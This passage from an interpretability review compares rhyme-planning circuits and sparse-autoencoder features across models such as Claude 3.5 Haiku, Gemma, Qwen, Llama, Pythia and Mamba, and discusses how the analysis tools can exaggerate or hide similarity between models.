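The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Both found that planning is weaker in smaller models. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line makes the intended rhyme more likely than chance, whereas Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a line written for a new rhyme suits it better than the original line does. Adding a whole activation difference may also change more of the plan than adjusting a few selected features.

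### The same information in a different place

In Haiku, changing the planned word worked only at the line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether this is also true of open models in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break that follows. Together with the other studies, their results give this picture:

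| Model | Where changing the activations changes the rhyme |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break |
| Gemma 2 9B | Last word and line break |
| Gemma 3 27B | Last word in earlier layers, then line break from about layer 30 |
| Qwen3 32B | Last word |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Last word |

In Gemma 3 27B, patching the line break at layer 33 produced the new rhyme 63% of the time. Ma and Rui traced this to five heads that carry information from the last word to the line break. Patching only this route produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, so the five heads account for most of the effect. These results come from five pairs of prompts, and the rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across them.

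Size does not explain why the Gemma models move the rhyme to the line break, since Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than both. Adding parameters to a Llama model does not seem to produce this behavior.

Ma and Rui also trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. In all three families, these worked better in the largest models. But patching at the line break had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B, so these models were getting the rhyme from somewhere else, even though the activations there contained information about it. The classifier results alone therefore don't show that large models converge on Haiku's method.

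Other circuits found in Haiku may have closer counterparts in other models. Hanna and Ameisen note that a circuit for multi-step questions in Gemma 2 2B looks similar to the one in Claude, despite the great difference in size. However, this compares two diagrams, and researchers choose how to group and name the features in them.

### Matching features between models

Matching individual features is more systematic but difficult, because two separately trained autoencoders have no built-in correspondence, as *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out.

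Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran pairs of models on the same text and matched each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. The model pairs included Pythia 70M and 160M, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

They then asked whether the paired features were arranged in a similar way. One of their measures starts with the distance between every two features in the same model:

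D(i, j) = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the features' directions. If the "king" feature is closer to "queen" than to "banana" in both models, and many other matching features also keep their relative distances, the two sets of distances will be correlated. Rotating all the directions in one model together does not change the correlation.

Lan and colleagues found high similarity in the middle layers of several pairs of models, well above that of randomly paired features. But they had first removed features that respond mainly to tokens such as punctuation and spaces, and kept only feature pairs whose strongest activations shared at least one word, which raised the scores considerably. The results show that many recognisable features have similar relationships in both models, but not that most features have a counterpart.

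Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, made a comparison with better baselines. They matched features between Pythia 160M and a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, which has no attention heads. They also compared Pythia with a retrained copy of itself, and compared two sets of autoencoders trained on the same copy:

| Comparison | Average correlation of best match |
|---|---|
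| Same Pythia model, retrained autoencoders | 0.81 |
| Pythia and a retrained copy | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |

Retraining the autoencoders on the same model lowered the correlation from 1 to 0.81. Retraining the model as well lowered it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowered it by a further 0.02. Most of the measured difference between Pythia and Mamba could therefore come from the autoencoders, and most of the rest from ordinary variation between training runs.

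The two models also seem to perform induction in a similar way. In the sequence "red lamp seven red", both combine information about "red" and "lamp" when they first appear, then retrieve "lamp" at the second "red". Pythia does this with attention heads. In Mamba, path patching showed that most of the effect passes through layer 17, where the model stores the combined information one position late, at "seven". Wang and colleagues don't know why it is stored late. They compared the two circuits by their overall structure and did not calculate a similarity score.

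Matching features appeared at about the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 layers usually had its counterpart near layer 12 of Mamba's 24. But *What, Where, and How* found that features for the structure of computer code were in early layers of a DeepSeek model and late layers of a Qwen model.

### Shared circuits in vision models

Two models can have matching features but use them differently. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026), Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues introduced Universal Circuits, a method for comparing whole circuits. They train one cross-layer transcoder on two models at once, so that both models share a single set of features. They then find the features each model needs to recognise a given type of image, such as photographs of rabbits.

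They tested the method on pairs of large vision models. The features shared by both models' circuits, typically a few hundred per pair, were enough to produce 89% to 98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy. Hundreds of other features were present in both models but belonged to only one model's circuit, so the models differed in how much they relied on these features. Similarly, Llama 3.1 70B represents a rhyme at the line break without using it there.

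The percentages compare the shared features with the full circuits the method found, so they don't measure how much of the original models' behaviour those circuits capture. A more demanding test, transferring a class from one model to another without training the second model further, succeeded. This result is harder to explain if the shared features exist only in the transcoder. The method has not yet achieved the same result in language models, where a circuit has to produce a sequence of words instead of one label.

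### Similarity that comes from the tool

All of these comparisons depend on a tool that researchers train to produce simple, recognisable features, so the tool could make two models look more alike than they are.

Wang and colleagues found that the best-matched features in Pythia and Mamba were mostly simple ones that respond to a single word, a suffix or a punctuation mark. These matches could come from the text itself. Any two models that read the same text will have activations that depend on the current token, so an autoencoder can easily find a "comma" feature in both. More complex features usually had lower correlations, even when they seemed to have the same meaning. The average correlation over all features can therefore be high even if the features that matter in an interesting circuit match poorly.

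A more direct risk of training one transcoder on two models is that it could merge two features that are usually active together but have different effects in unusual cases. The penalty on activity encourages this because it favors describing both models with the same features wherever possible. A useful control would be to train the same kind of transcoder on two models known to use different algorithms, such as the ones Sun and Toneva built by hand, and check whether it keeps the algorithms separate.

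Human interpretation can make circuits in two models look more similar than they are. Ameisen and colleagues took 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A researcher drawing a diagram might still group several features under one label, "say during". If researchers do this for two models, the diagrams may match even if the individual features don't. Ameisen and colleagues also report that they mislabelled some addition features until they tested them on every pair of numbers.

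The tool can also hide similarity, as the 0.81 for a single Pythia model shows. And a transcoder may reproduce an MLP's output through a different computation from the model's. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the 18-layer model and its replacement in the same way, the changes one layer later had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, and agreement got worse in later layers.

For these reasons, the best evidence comes from intervening directly on the original models. The patching experiments on rhymes, which did not need an autoencoder or transcoder, found a shared mechanism in most of the models and a clear exception in Gemma.

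### How large are the models in causal tests?

Causal tests of circuits have reached at least 70 billion parameters, in Chinchilla and Llama 3.1 70B. Only the Llama result compares models of different sizes. Ma and Rui ran the same patching test on smaller Llama 3 models, starting at 1 billion parameters, and found that they all rely on the last word of the first line. This shows where the information comes from at each size, but Ma and Rui did not trace the attention heads that use it in the Llama models.

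Researchers have tested the circuits they first worked out in small transformers on models smaller than the large production ones. Crosbie and Shutova ablated induction heads in a model with 20 billion parameters, and Tigges and colleagues traced the indirect-object circuit in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion. Haiku's size is hard to compare with these because it is not public, and the model is now two years old.

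Xu writes that if the differences between Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE also exist between models with 70 billion parameters or more, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not transfer to Claude or GPT-4, and researchers would have to analyse each model separately. The rhyming results partly fit this prediction, since Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B differ. Xu suggests that it may be more productive to look for patterns shared by a class of models, such as a reliance on previous-token heads in mixture-of-experts models, though that example is so far a hypothesis based on OLMoE alone.
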